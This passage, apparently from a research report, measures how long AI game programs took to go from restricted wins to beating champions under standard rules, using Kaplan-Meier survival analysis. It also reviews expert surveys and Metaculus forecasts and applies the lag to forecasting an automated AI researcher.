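Contests that never produced a restricted win have no lag to measure, so they don't appear here. One example is the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for full-sized driverless racing cars. Wurman and colleagues note that in 2021 it replaced its planned head-to-head race with time trials and simple obstacle avoidance.

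A fairer comparison is whether each case reached line A within five years of its start. Chess, Go, shogi and poker did not when measured from their earliest starting points. Among the cases that began after 2020, drone racing, Stratego and the narrow form of Gran Turismo did, although Stratego's first win was at the full game. Bridge and Diplomacy are still open. This weakly suggests shorter lags, but only drone racing would remain if Gran Turismo were judged on the full game and Stratego were left out.

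## How long were the lags overall, and what ended them?

Thirteen games have a publicised restricted win and a record clear enough to date what followed. The table lists them by the date of that win. Lags are in years up to 5 December 2026. "Open" means open on that day, and a plus sign marks a lag that is still growing.

| Game | Restricted win | Line A | Lag to A | Line B | Lag to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
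| Checkers | 1962 | January 1995 | 32 | 2007 | 45 |
| Backgammon | 1979 | by 2009 | 30 | by 2009 | 30 |
| Othello | 1980 | August 1997 | 17 | August 1997 | 17 |
| Chess | November 1988 | May 1997 | 8.5 | December 2006 | 18 |
| Go | March 2008 | March 2016 | 8.0 | May 2017 | 9.2 |
| Poker | July 2008 | May 2019 | 10.9 | open | 18.4+ |
| Shogi | October 2010 | May 2017 | 6.6 | open | 16.2+ |
| Dota 2 | August 2017 | open | 9.3+ | open | 9.3+ |
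| StarCraft II | December 2018 | open | 8.0+ | open | 8.0+ |
| Gran Turismo (full game) | July 2021 | open | 5.4+ | open | 5.4+ |
| Bridge | March 2022 | open | 4.7+ | open | 4.7+ |
| Drone racing | June 2022 | April 2025 | 2.8 | open | 4.4+ |
| Diplomacy | 2022 | open | 4+ | open | 4+ |

Some entries are judgement calls. Backgammon's true lag is somewhere between 13 and 30 years, and the entry uses the upper limit. Othello's single match counts for both lines because the score was so lopsided. Checkers had no such match, so its line B date is that of the 2007 proof, which made a repeat match unnecessary. Shogi has no line B date yet because the professionals had shorter thinking time.

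Stratego and Generals.io are missing because programs won at the full game first. Honor of Kings has a restricted milestone but no known date for unrestricted mastery. GamesBeat reports that in August 2019 a Tencent program that used eight heroes played five professionals and visitors to a Shanghai trade show, and that it won 99.81% of its 2,100 public games.

### The median of the finished cases

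Eight of the thirteen games reached line A, with lags of 2.8, 6.6, 8.0, 8.5, 10.9, 17, 30 and 32 years. The median lag was 9.7 years.

That figure is too low because it ignores the five games that haven't reached unrestricted mastery. Long lags are more likely than short ones to still be unfinished, so leaving out the unfinished cases removes mostly long lags.

Bouaziz's *The effect of ignoring censoring in survival analysis* describes two studies that compared the lifespans of left-handed and right-handed people. They found that right-handers lived nine years longer on average, but they included only people who had died. Left-handedness was rarer among people born earlier, partly because schools made children use their right hand. Many left-handers were therefore still young and alive, and those who had already died tended to have died young.

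Bouaziz also measured this error in a simulation where the true average wait was 5. When half the waits were unfinished, averaging only the finished ones gave about 2.8. When a tenth were unfinished, it gave about 4.7. Larger samples did not help, because the error comes from which waits are left out.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Statisticians call an open case right-censored because they know only the minimum length of the wait. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses such cases without guessing when they will end. Medical researchers use it mostly to study deaths, but it works for any kind of wait. *Survival probabilities (the Kaplan-Meier method)* applies it to women trying to conceive, some of whom had not conceived when follow-up ended.

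The estimate is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all completion times up to t

S(t) is the share of cases still waiting after t years. At each completion time, d is the number of cases that finish and n is the number whose wait has lasted at least that long. An open case counts in n only up to its current length.

| Lag (years) | Game | Still waiting (n) | Finished (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
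| 2.8 | Drone racing | 13 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| 4 to 5.4 | Diplomacy, bridge, Gran Turismo (open) | – | 0 | – | 0.923 |
| 6.6 | Shogi | 9 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.821 |
| 8.0 | Go | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.718 |
| 8.0 | StarCraft II (open) | – | 0 | – | 0.718 |
| 8.5 | Chess | 6 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.598 |
| 9.3 | Dota 2 (open) | – | 0 | – | 0.598 |
| 10.9 | Poker | 4 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.449 |
| 17 | Othello | 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.299 |
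| 30 | Backgammon | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| 32 | Checkers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All 13 games waited at least 2.8 years. Drone racing finished at that point, so the estimated share still unfinished is 12/13, or 0.923. Three open games have not yet reached 6.6 years, which leaves nine games when shogi finishes at that point. Eight of those nine remain unfinished, so the estimated share falls to 0.923 × 0.889 = 0.821. The later rows are calculated the same way.

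Go's lag and StarCraft II's wait up to 5 December 2026 are both listed as 8.0 years and are equal to the day, at a week short of eight years. When one case finishes after the same length of time that another has been open, the open case counts as still waiting. StarCraft II is therefore one of the eight cases counted in Go's row, but it is no longer counted in chess's row.

The Kaplan-Meier median lag is 10.9 years, only 1.2 years longer than the median for finished cases. The difference is small because three of the five games still open began in 2021 or later, too recently to raise the estimate much. The gap is clearer at nine years, when half of the finished cases were still waiting, compared with a Kaplan-Meier estimate of 60%.

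Ignoring the open cases matters much more for line B, where eight of the 13 games are open. The five finished lags are 9.2, 17, 18, 30 and 45 years, with a median of 18. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which includes the open cases, gives a median of 30 years. The share of games still waiting is multiplied by 7/8 when Go finishes, 4/5 when Othello does and 3/4 when chess does, which leaves 0.525 after 18 years. It first drops below half at the next finish, backgammon's at 30 years.

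Honor of Kings can also be included in the calculation. According to MedCalc, a maker of statistics software, a case with an unknown end should leave on the last date when the event was known not to have happened. In November 2020, 1.3 years after the August 2019 win, *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described unrestricted games of this type as far from mastered. Including the game doesn't change the result, because it leaves the calculation before the first lag ended, at 2.8 years.

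### How far one decision moves the median

| Change to the line A cases | Median of finished cases | Kaplan-Meier median |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| poker ends with Libratus's two-player win in 2017 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| poker starts with Libratus's win instead of Polaris's | 8.2 | 17 |
| poker is still open, because nobody has tested uneven stacks and tournament prizes | 8.5 | 17 |
| chess starts with the 1978 win over David Levy | 14 | 17 |
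| checkers starts with Chinook's first win over Tinsley in 1992 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| StarCraft II closes with Serral's loss in the arcade | 8.5 | 10.9 |
| the same, and Gran Turismo means a short race on three known tracks | 8.2 | 8.5 |

The second change to poker starts its clock in 2017, which cuts its lag from 10.9 years to 2.3 but raises the Kaplan-Meier median to 17 years. In the original calculation, only four games were left when poker finished, so its finish cut the remaining share by a quarter and took the curve below half. With the shorter lag, the share still waiting after chess is 0.508, and no other game finishes until Othello at 17 years.

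The median lag can therefore be anywhere from 8.6 to 17 years, depending only on which poker win it is measured from and which version of poker counts as the full game. Popular accounts often make these choices without discussing them. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, dates AI's victory over humans at poker to Libratus in 2017.

Leaving out one game at a time has a similar effect. Removing any one of shogi, Go, chess or poker raises the median from 10.9 years to 17, while removing any one of the other nine leaves it unchanged. The line B median is just as easily changed. If Ponanza's four wins out of four are enough to close shogi on line B despite the shorter thinking time, that median falls from 30 years to 18.

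A formula by Major Greenwood, which D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, explain, gives the uncertainty of the curve itself:

Var S(t) = S(t)² × sum of d / (n(n − d)) over completion times up to t

After chess, the four terms add up to 0.071, and the standard error of the 0.60 share is 0.16. The share of games still without unrestricted mastery after nine years could therefore plausibly be from 28% to 91%. A standard method, described by GraphPad, gives a range for the median by including every time at which the curve is statistically compatible with one half. In its simplest form, this method gives a range of 8 to 30 years.

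The right-hand side of the curve is the least reliable part, because everything beyond 11 years comes from three games, all of which had their restricted win by 1980. OncLive, a news site for cancer doctors, advises scepticism when half of a survival curve comes from five patients.

D'Arrigo and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method, and these games fit none of them well. The first is that exact dates are available, but backgammon has only a range. The second is that cases that began early and late have the same chances, but a program in 1980 had far slower computers and far fewer researchers behind it than one in 2022. The third is that censoring is unrelated to the outcome.

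The table cuts off every open case on the same day, which in one sense satisfies the third assumption. If each case were instead cut off when its project stopped, Dota 2 would leave the calculation in April 2019 and StarCraft II in November 2019, and the estimated share still waiting after nine years would fall from 60% to 52%. That lower figure would describe games that somebody keeps working on only if teams stop for reasons unrelated to how hard the rest of the problem is. OpenAI went back to a small hero pool because progress with 25 heroes was too slow, so that condition is doubtful.

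No formula can correct for how games got into this table. Every game in it with a restricted win before 2017 has reached line A. This may be because those games have had more time, but people are also more likely to remember games that ended with a famous match. If a program won a handicap game in 1985 and AI made no further progress in that game, the win would be hard to find today. If there are many such cases, even the Kaplan-Meier median is too low.

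The 13 cases suggest that programs typically took about a decade to go from a restricted win to beating a champion, but they are too few to distinguish a typical lag of eight years from one of 17.

### What ended each wait

| Game | Did the first team reach line A? | What ended the wait, or left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | yes | more computing on the same method |
| Backgammon | no | new method: neural networks that learn by self-play |
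| Othello | no | better judgement of positions, learned from games, and faster computers |
| Checkers | no | a new project after 23 years without a serious attempt |
| Shogi | no | steady improvement, then a title holder's agreement to play |
| Go | no | new method: neural networks combined with search |
| Poker | no | new method: recalculating the strategy during the hand |
| Drone racing | no | new control method and a public contest |
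| Dota 2 | – | project stopped |
| StarCraft II | – | project stopped |
| Gran Turismo | – | open, because the developer has been building a product for ordinary players |
| Bridge | – | open, with no public match that includes bidding |
| Diplomacy | – | open, with no match against a field of top players |

In seven of the eight games that reached line A, a different team got there from the one that had scored the restricted win. MoGo's developers did not build AlphaGo, and the Zurich group that built Swift did not win in Abu Dhabi. The first programs in those games never reached unrestricted mastery, so the lag can't be the time they took to improve.

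The change of team doesn't prove that a new method mattered, because a new team might have used the old method on bigger computers. Poker offers the best evidence that a new method did matter. Pluribus computed its stored strategy in eight days on a 64-core server, or about 12,300 hours of work by a single core. A university could probably have found that much computing in 2008. Poker researchers lacked a way to search during a hand without making the rock-paper-scissors mistake, and a way to do so with little computing power in six-player games. Pluribus still used a form of the self-play method from Polaris's time.

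In Go, neural networks and much more hardware arrived together. The networks probably mattered more, because the Go program Zen, which had much less money behind it, also improved quickly once its developers adopted them.

The drone result is harder to interpret because so much besides the control method had changed since the Zurich races. Without the organisers' contest, the lag might also still be open, however good the technology was. Shogi's end date also depended on people, since a reigning title holder had to play a program.

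Commercial development helped with line B but did not end any of the lags to line A. IBM dismantled Deep Blue, so it could never repeat its win. Deep Fritz, which beat Kramnik nine years later, was sold to chess players, so its makers had a reason to keep improving it. Backgammon's eXtreme Gammon was also commercial. Commercial development had the opposite effect in Gran Turismo, where the company that took Sophy from three cars to more than 500 also chose to make it beatable.

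### When nobody carries on

For most of the lags in Dota 2 and StarCraft II, the original team was no longer working on the game. OpenAI competed publicly at Dota 2 for less than two of the nine years since its first win. DeepMind's last known StarCraft II match came 11 months after its first, and seven years have passed since then. Similarly, nobody made a serious attempt at checkers for 23 years of the 32-year lag, between 1966, when Samuel's program lost to the title contenders, and 1989, when Schaeffer started Chinook.

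Other groups also worked on StarCraft II, but mostly with a different aim. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a Tencent agent trained with limited computing resources. *SCC* (2020), on the agent StarCraft Commander, emphasizes efficient training on a single map, although AlphaStar had already played on several. In 2023 researchers had three top professionals play 20 games each against another program, again on one map. The program's win rate dropped as the professionals learned its habits, but it did not fall below half. These projects improved training efficiency and robustness, but they left the remaining restrictions in place or brought old ones back.

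After a famous win, the first team has often had most of the publicity already, and removing the last restrictions is expensive and brings little more. A second team can more easily publish a cheaper program than a slightly more complete victory. These incentives could leave the restrictions in place for a long time even if removing them were not technically hard.

Training a single system also seems to take up little of a lag. AlphaStar's league trained for 44 days, and Pluribus computed its strategy in eight. OpenAI trained one Dota 2 program for ten months, the longest of these runs, but later trained a stronger version from scratch in two months. These figures leave out the years that researchers spent on failed ideas, which are also part of any lag.

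### Chess as a counterexample

Hsu's group built Deep Thought, which beat Larsen in 1988, and then Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997. Both programs used alpha-beta search on special-purpose chips. Deep Thought examined roughly 700,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue about 200 million. If each extra half-move takes six times as much work, that increase is worth about three half-moves of depth. Better evaluation of positions, developed with help from grandmasters, also contributed. Because nobody had to invent a new kind of chess program, the lag of eight and a half years measures how long it took to improve the first system.

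Chess differed from the other games in two ways. More computing reliably fixed the program's mistakes, because a deeper search finds tactics that a shallower one misses. In Go, more playouts mostly repeated the same misjudgements, and in two-player poker a larger simplified version of the game still rounded off the opponent's bets. Chess also had a sponsor, IBM, that kept paying for years after the first headlines and wanted the match against the champion.

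Dota 2 shows why both conditions matter. OpenAI's program went from losing to professionals to beating them within eight months, which OpenAI credits to more training. As in chess, the improvement came from scaling up the original system. But the program still played with the same small hero pool, and OpenAI stopped before finding out whether further scaling would have let it play with a larger one.

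The cases only partly support the idea that the length of a lag depended on when the next method arrived or whether anyone chose to continue the work. A new method was the main reason the lag ended in backgammon, Go and poker, and probably in drone racing. Most of the wait in checkers, Dota 2 and StarCraft II happened because a project had stopped or there was no project. Chess contradicts the idea, and the other five cases are mixed or unclear. An observer in the first year or two would have struggled to tell which kind of case they were watching, since Go's handicaps also fell quickly at first.

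### Years from beginner to superhuman play

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, has measured a longer interval, from the first program that could play like a human beginner to the first that was better than the best humans.

| Game | Beginner to superhuman, by AI Impacts | Lag to line A | Lag to line B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 49 years (1957–2006) | 8.5 | 18 |
| Checkers | about 38 years (1956–1994) | 32 | 45 |
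| Go | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| StarCraft | about 21 years (1998–2018) | open | open |

For chess and Go, the end points match line B, so the two measures can be combined. AI Impacts starts the chess clock in 1957 with a program it rates at about 800 Elo, which is beginner level. Programs then took 31 years to reach the win over Larsen and 18 more to reach line B. In Go, Grace finds that programs were already better than beginners by 1987, so at least 21 years passed before MoGo's win on the small board and about nine after it. In both games, roughly two thirds of the time from beginner level to line B came before the restricted win. The lags leave out this earlier period because they begin only when a program can already beat a professional at something.

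The 32-year lag in checkers is closer to the beginner-to-champion measure than to the lags in chess and Go, because the man Samuel's program beat in 1962 was not a leading player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts its count only six years earlier, in 1956, and warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. This difference is another reason to distrust the right-hand end of the Kaplan-Meier curve.

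The StarCraft figure can't be compared with the others. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, ends the period with AlphaStar's 5–0 win over MaNa in December 2018, but notes that the win showed a high professional level of play, not that AlphaStar was the stronger player. That match is part of the restricted win that starts StarCraft II's lag. By the standard used for chess, reaching superhuman play has therefore taken at least 28 years so far. The measure also combines two games, starting with the original StarCraft in 1998 and ending with StarCraft II.

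AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that programs take decades to cross the range of human ability. Its durations have the same bias as the median of the finished cases, because they come mostly from tasks where machines had already crossed that range. Its one unfinished example is physical manipulation by robots. It also notes that most of its examples are board games, and the faster ones come from elsewhere. At the quiz show Jeopardy!, a computer went from the level of a lesser champion to that of the best players in two or three years. In image classification, programs took only three years to go from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts (2020).

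Long lags like these describe a whole field of research, including the years when few people worked on a game and computers were slow. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in hours. A forum discussion, *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, excludes those hours from its own measure because the first programs to play at a low human level had appeared decades earlier. Both measures are legitimate, but the 49 years include the time it took to build faster computers and improve the older kind of chess program, which didn't learn the game by itself, while AlphaZero's designers started with fast computers and a method that learned the game by itself.

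## Did forecasters see the milestones and the delays coming?

StarCraft II is the only game for which forecasters gave dates for both a first win and a win at something close to the unrestricted game. The first win came about half a year sooner than they expected. The unrestricted win still hasn't happened in public, more than four years after the date by which they gave it a 50% chance. The very few forecasts for other games don't consistently show the same pattern.

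### Two early forecasts about chess

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In the speech, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired by the same deadline. They admitted that very few programs of this kind had succeeded so far. The chess programs they could cite knew only the rudiments of the game.

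Deep Blue beat Kasparov about 40 years after the speech, four times as long as they had predicted. In an email exchange the year after Deep Blue's win (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. That is fair if the aim was to say what computers would eventually do, but the chess prediction had a deadline and missed it by about 30 years.

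The other forecast was narrower. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes a party at an AI conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, where David Levy, then Scottish chess champion, beat the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Two more computer scientists joined the bet later.

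By early 1977 the program Chess 4.5 had a rating of 2070 to Levy's 2375, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Chess match* (1977). By the Elo formula in section one, it should have scored about 0.15 points a game against him. Hans Berliner, who was about to comment on a match between them, gave the machine about a one in ten chance, which fits the ratings well. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program's successor. He won a second, five-year bet in 1984 and lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*. By then he hadn't competed seriously for more than ten years.

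McCarthy's forecast was therefore 11 years too early. Some later experts were too pessimistic. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 conference panel that could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, which happened 13 years later.

### What the surveys asked

Four surveys between 2016 and 2023 asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones, several of them in games. The sources, in survey order, are *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

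| Survey | When people answered | Respondents | What the milestone questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 352 (21% of those contacted) | when the task would be feasible |
| 2019 | mostly September–October 2019 | 296 new, plus 49 from the 2016 survey | when someone would have done it publicly |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 (17%) | when the task would be feasible |
| 2023 | autumn 2023 | 2,778 | when the task would be feasible |

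A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Zhang and colleagues changed this definition in 2019 to make it easier to tell whether a forecast had come true.

Dota 2 and StarCraft II have stayed open cases largely because OpenAI and DeepMind stopped playing public matches, and respondents asked when a milestone will be "feasible" are meant to ignore that. A forecast of feasibility can therefore be right even if nobody ever plays the match. Forecasts of public achievement cover both the difficulty of the task and a lab's willingness to attempt it, but the survey that asked for them had only 36 or 37 answers per milestone on average.

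### Questions about restrictions

Several questions in the 2016 survey were about programs without an advantage they usually have. In the full wording, given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the StarCraft question asked when a program would beat the best players at least half the time "given a video of the screen", without the exact game data that AlphaStar later received.

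The Go question came two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so its milestone was harder. A program had to beat the best players after training on no more games than they had played. The question included estimates that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and that Lee had played about 50,000 in his life. Practice doesn't count as a restriction under the test in section one, but the answers still show how long researchers thought it would take to remove this advantage.

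The table shows the 2016 answers. The second column is the combined forecast that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published. The next two columns come from separate halves of the sample, one asked for dates and the other for probabilities.

| Milestone | Years to even odds, combined | Years to even odds, median answer | Chance within 10 years, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best humans | 3 | 4 | 90% |
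| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 3 | 70% |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from a video of the screen | 6 | 5 | 70% |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 | 5 | 40% |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 8.8 | 10 | 50% |
| Match a novice at a random new game within 10 minutes of play | 12.4 | 10 | 25% |
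| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 17.6 | 8.5 | 10% |

The researchers did not expect the restrictions to disappear quickly. Their combined forecast for Go gave a 50% chance by about 2034, later than for any other game on the list. The three questions that limited practice had three of the four longest waits, and the other was the Atari question with no limit on practice.

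The Go answers also contradict each other. Respondents who gave dates expected a 50% chance after 8.5 years, but those who gave probabilities expected only a 10% chance after ten. With a gap this large, the survey is weak evidence of when researchers expected this milestone, except that they did not expect it soon.

The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Both teams fitted a curve to each person's three answers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues averaged the curves' probabilities at each date, while Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two numbers that define a curve. With the 2016 answers, averaging gives early 2025 for all Atari games and taking medians gives late 2033.

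### How the surveys scored

Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 respondents expected 3.92 milestones to be met by January 2022, with a 95% range of one to seven. Two were met, both in games. Pluribus met the poker milestone in 2019, and in March 2020 DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on Atari games. The 2019 respondents expected 1.65 milestones to be met, and one was. Neither shortfall is statistically significant.

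Zhang and colleagues calculated that the poker forecast gave even odds of reaching the milestone by mid-2021, about two years after Pluribus. The original method put that date in early 2020, about half a year after Pluribus, and the median date among people who gave one was almost exactly right. But the World Series of Poker consists of tournaments with uneven stacks and prizes, and Pluribus did not play under those conditions. A lab could probably have adapted Pluribus's methods within a year, so it is reasonable to call the milestone feasible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

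The Atari forecasts were much too late. Even the 2019 respondents, who answered five or six months before Agent57 appeared, gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2024.

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for all 32 milestones as of February 2023. He judged that ten milestones had been met, against about nine expected. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone was met, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The surveyed researchers scored 0.21, and making every forecast 1.5 times earlier or later would have worsened their score.

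Levermore concluded that AI had advanced more slowly in games than the researchers expected. He counted only poker as met among the seven milestones in the table above, while his probabilities imply that the researchers expected 2.7. If those probabilities had been accurate and the milestones independent, there would have been about a one in eight chance of one or none being met, so the shortfall is only weak evidence that the researchers were too optimistic.

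The Brier score for these seven is 0.11, better than for the full list, because the researchers were confident about poker and gave low probabilities to three milestones that he judged unmet. One of the three is the Atari milestone, which Zhang and colleagues counted as met. Both readings are defensible, since the question asks about all Atari games and Agent57's benchmark has only 57. Counting the milestone as met raises the score to 0.23 and leaves the researchers' forecast less than one milestone too low.

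The StarCraft milestone was also hard to judge. In the forum discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore wrote that readers' comments had changed his mind about whether it had been met. The version AI Impacts published lists it as unmet.

Three more surveys over the next seven years did little to settle the matter. The 2022 and 2023 surveys reused the 2016 milestones, including any that might already have been reached. Between those two surveys, researchers' forecasts for Go and StarCraft each moved by less than two years, and neither change was statistically significant. By contrast, their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

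The ten-year forecasts from 2016 reached their deadline in mid-2026, after Levermore's analysis. The median respondent had given the StarCraft milestone a 70% chance of being met by then, but no program has publicly beaten the best players while playing from a video of the screen. The respondents may still have been right that a leading lab could do it, since no lab is known to have tried this version at full scale and AlphaStar's last known matches against people were in 2019.

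### What forecasters on Metaculus expected

On the website Metaculus, people predict the probabilities or dates of future events, and the site combines their predictions into a community forecast. Three of its questions concern the games in this report.

*In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) asked about Go. The community's final forecast, from 131 forecasters, was 90%, and AlphaGo went on to beat Lee Sedol. The forecast is less impressive than it looks because AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui in private ten weeks before the question opened on 22 December 2015. DeepMind announced that result in January, and the question stayed open until 1 March, so forecasters had more than a month to take it into account.

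StarCraft II was a better test. For Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, 258 forecasters gave a median date of 8 August 2019, with the middle half of the forecast running from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020. The question resolved on 24 January 2019, when DeepMind revealed AlphaStar's wins, six and a half months before the median and five days before the start of the middle half. If forecasts are well calibrated, events should happen this early about a quarter of the time. AlphaStar had won the matches in December 2018, so forecasters were a little further off about the play itself.

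They did much worse on Dota 2. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches* covered The International in August 2018. The community gave OpenAI Five an 89% chance, with the middle half of forecasts between 75% and 95%, but it lost both its games. Metaculus gives 0 points for a steady forecast of 50% and 100 for complete certainty in the right answer. The community scored −142.5, about what a steady forecast of 81% would have earned.

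Only 48 people answered that question, and its deadline made the error look larger. The program beat the world champions under similar restrictions eight months later. A question about the date of such a win would probably have shown an error of months, as the StarCraft question did. Still, forecasters put too much weight on the program's rapid progress against weaker opponents.

### First wins and full games

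The table sorts the forecasts by the type of win they covered. "Full game" means a win close to line A (beating a champion under standard rules), and the other group covers wins that allowed restrictions or weaker opponents. The table leaves out Atari and Angry Birds because they have no comparable lag.

| Forecast | What had to happen | Expected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 1968 | beat Levy at chess | by 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
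| Metaculus, StarCraft II | first impressive win | August 2019 | January 2019 | 6½ months too late |
| Metaculus, Dota 2 | win most games at The International | 89% | lost both games | too early; beat champions 8 months later |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | full game: chess | by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Metaculus, Go | full game, against any professional | 90% in 2016 | happened | none |
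| 2016 survey, poker | full game | early 2020 to mid-2021 | 2019 | ½ to 2 years too late |
| 2016 survey, StarCraft II | full game, from the screen | mid-2022 | not publicly done | at least 4 years too early |

The table doesn't show that forecasters systematically underestimated how long restrictions last. If they had, the full-game forecasts should be mostly too early and the first-win forecasts should not, but two of the three full-game forecasts and two of the four first-win forecasts were too early. The size of the errors depends more on when people made the forecast. The two early chess forecasts were off by 11 and 30 years, while most of the later ones were off by less than two years. Simon, Newell and McCarthy were predicting from programs that were far from the target, whereas the Metaculus questions usually concerned a team that was already close.

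StarCraft II fits the idea that forecasters are worse at predicting the end of restrictions, and it is the fairest single comparison because the game is the same. But the two forecasts came from different groups more than a year apart, and one was about feasibility while the other was about a public win. The survey question also excluded the data feed entirely, which is stricter than this report's standard for line A. One game with these complications can't show that the idea holds generally.

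More questions about games would help only if they asked how long the restrictions would last after a restricted win, and none of these did. The closest is a Metaculus question about when an AI will first prove superhuman at Diplomacy, a game where programs had already beaten good players in the silent version by 2022. In late 2025, 101 forecasters gave a median date of July 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from May 2026 to July 2029. That implies a lag of about five years, less than half the median of 10.9 years for the 13 games. The forecast gave a one-in-four chance of success by May 2026, but by December 2026 no win over a field of the best players had been reported. The next two and a half years will be a fair test of the forecast.

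## Can the lags anchor forecasts of broader AI capabilities?

In games, AI success at the full version typically followed success at a restricted version by about a decade. A forecaster using this lag as an anchor would predict that, once an AI system succeeds at a narrowed version of some other task, success at the full version will probably follow after a similar delay. This assumes that the new task resembles the games in whatever made them take as long as they did.

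Forecasters call this method reference-class forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in the 1970s because people planning a project tend to focus on its details and ignore how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later turned it into a procedure for setting budgets. The planner picks a group of similar finished projects, looks at the range of their results, and judges where the new project falls within it. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost about 45% more than planned on average, so a planner who estimates $100 million for a railway should start from $145 million and change that figure only for a good reason.

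The hard part is choosing the reference class. An AI system that can do short research tasks could belong with the 13 games, earlier kinds of office software or last year's benchmarks, and each class gives a different forecast date.

### A worked forecast

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As in the game cases, a restricted success came first, on 6 September 2026, and a fuller version is still to come.

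The Kaplan-Meier curve from the 13 games puts the median completion date in August 2037. The middle half of the forecast runs from 2034 to 2056. Changing only how poker is counted can move the median as early as spring 2035 or as late as autumn 2043.

The curve puts the chance of success by March 2028 at zero because no game took less than 2.8 years, but 13 cases are too few to rule it out. A simple correction is to use the total waiting time. Together the games waited 147 years, and eight finished, which is a rate of 5.4% a year, or a chance of about 8% over 18 months. Leaving out checkers, backgammon and Othello, which had their restricted wins by 1980, raises the rate to 7.3% a year and the chance to about 10%.

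The rate was not steady, though. Only drone racing finished in its first five years, out of 61 years of waiting by all the games in that period. Between the fifth and eleventh years, four games finished in 40 years of waiting, and after that three finished in 46. If the automated researcher followed these rates, its chance of arriving by March 2028 would be just over 2%, and the forecast would change like this as the years passed:

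| Still not done in | Years waited | Chance of completion in the next year | Median completion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 0 | 2% | late 2037 |
| September 2027 | 1 | 2% | early 2038 |
| September 2029 | 3 | 2% | mid-2038 |
| September 2031 | 5 | 10% | early 2039 |
| September 2034 | 8 | 10% | late 2043 |
| September 2037 | 11 | 6% | spring 2048 |

Each early year without success moves the median back by only about three months, because the games rarely reached unrestricted mastery that early either. A forecaster who still saw no automated researcher in 2031 would consider success more likely in the following year than in any year before it. Later years without success move the median back much further. The jump to 10% depends on just four games (shogi, Go, chess and poker), so the pattern is suggestive at best.

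### What games and benchmarks have in common

Games are attractive as a reference class because their milestones have dates. The date of Ke Jie's loss to AlphaGo is on record, whereas AI's mastery of translation has no clear date. People who disagree about whether that loss counts as mastery of Go can at least say which milestone they mean.

The restrictions also have close counterparts in the benchmarks that AI companies use:

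| Kind of restriction | In a game | In a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| fewer options | 17 heroes in Dota 2 | only tasks that software can grade |
| ready-made input | exact data feed in StarCraft II | a problem statement that contains everything needed |
| an easy standard of success | one win in a short match | success in half of attempts |
| untested weaknesses | opponents who cannot study old games | code that passes its tests but has no users yet |

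The games that AI has yet to master without restrictions are also useful, because stories about AI progress mostly feature narrow successes that led to broader ones. A forecaster who remembers only AlphaGo would underestimate how long AI takes to get from a restricted version of a task to the full one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

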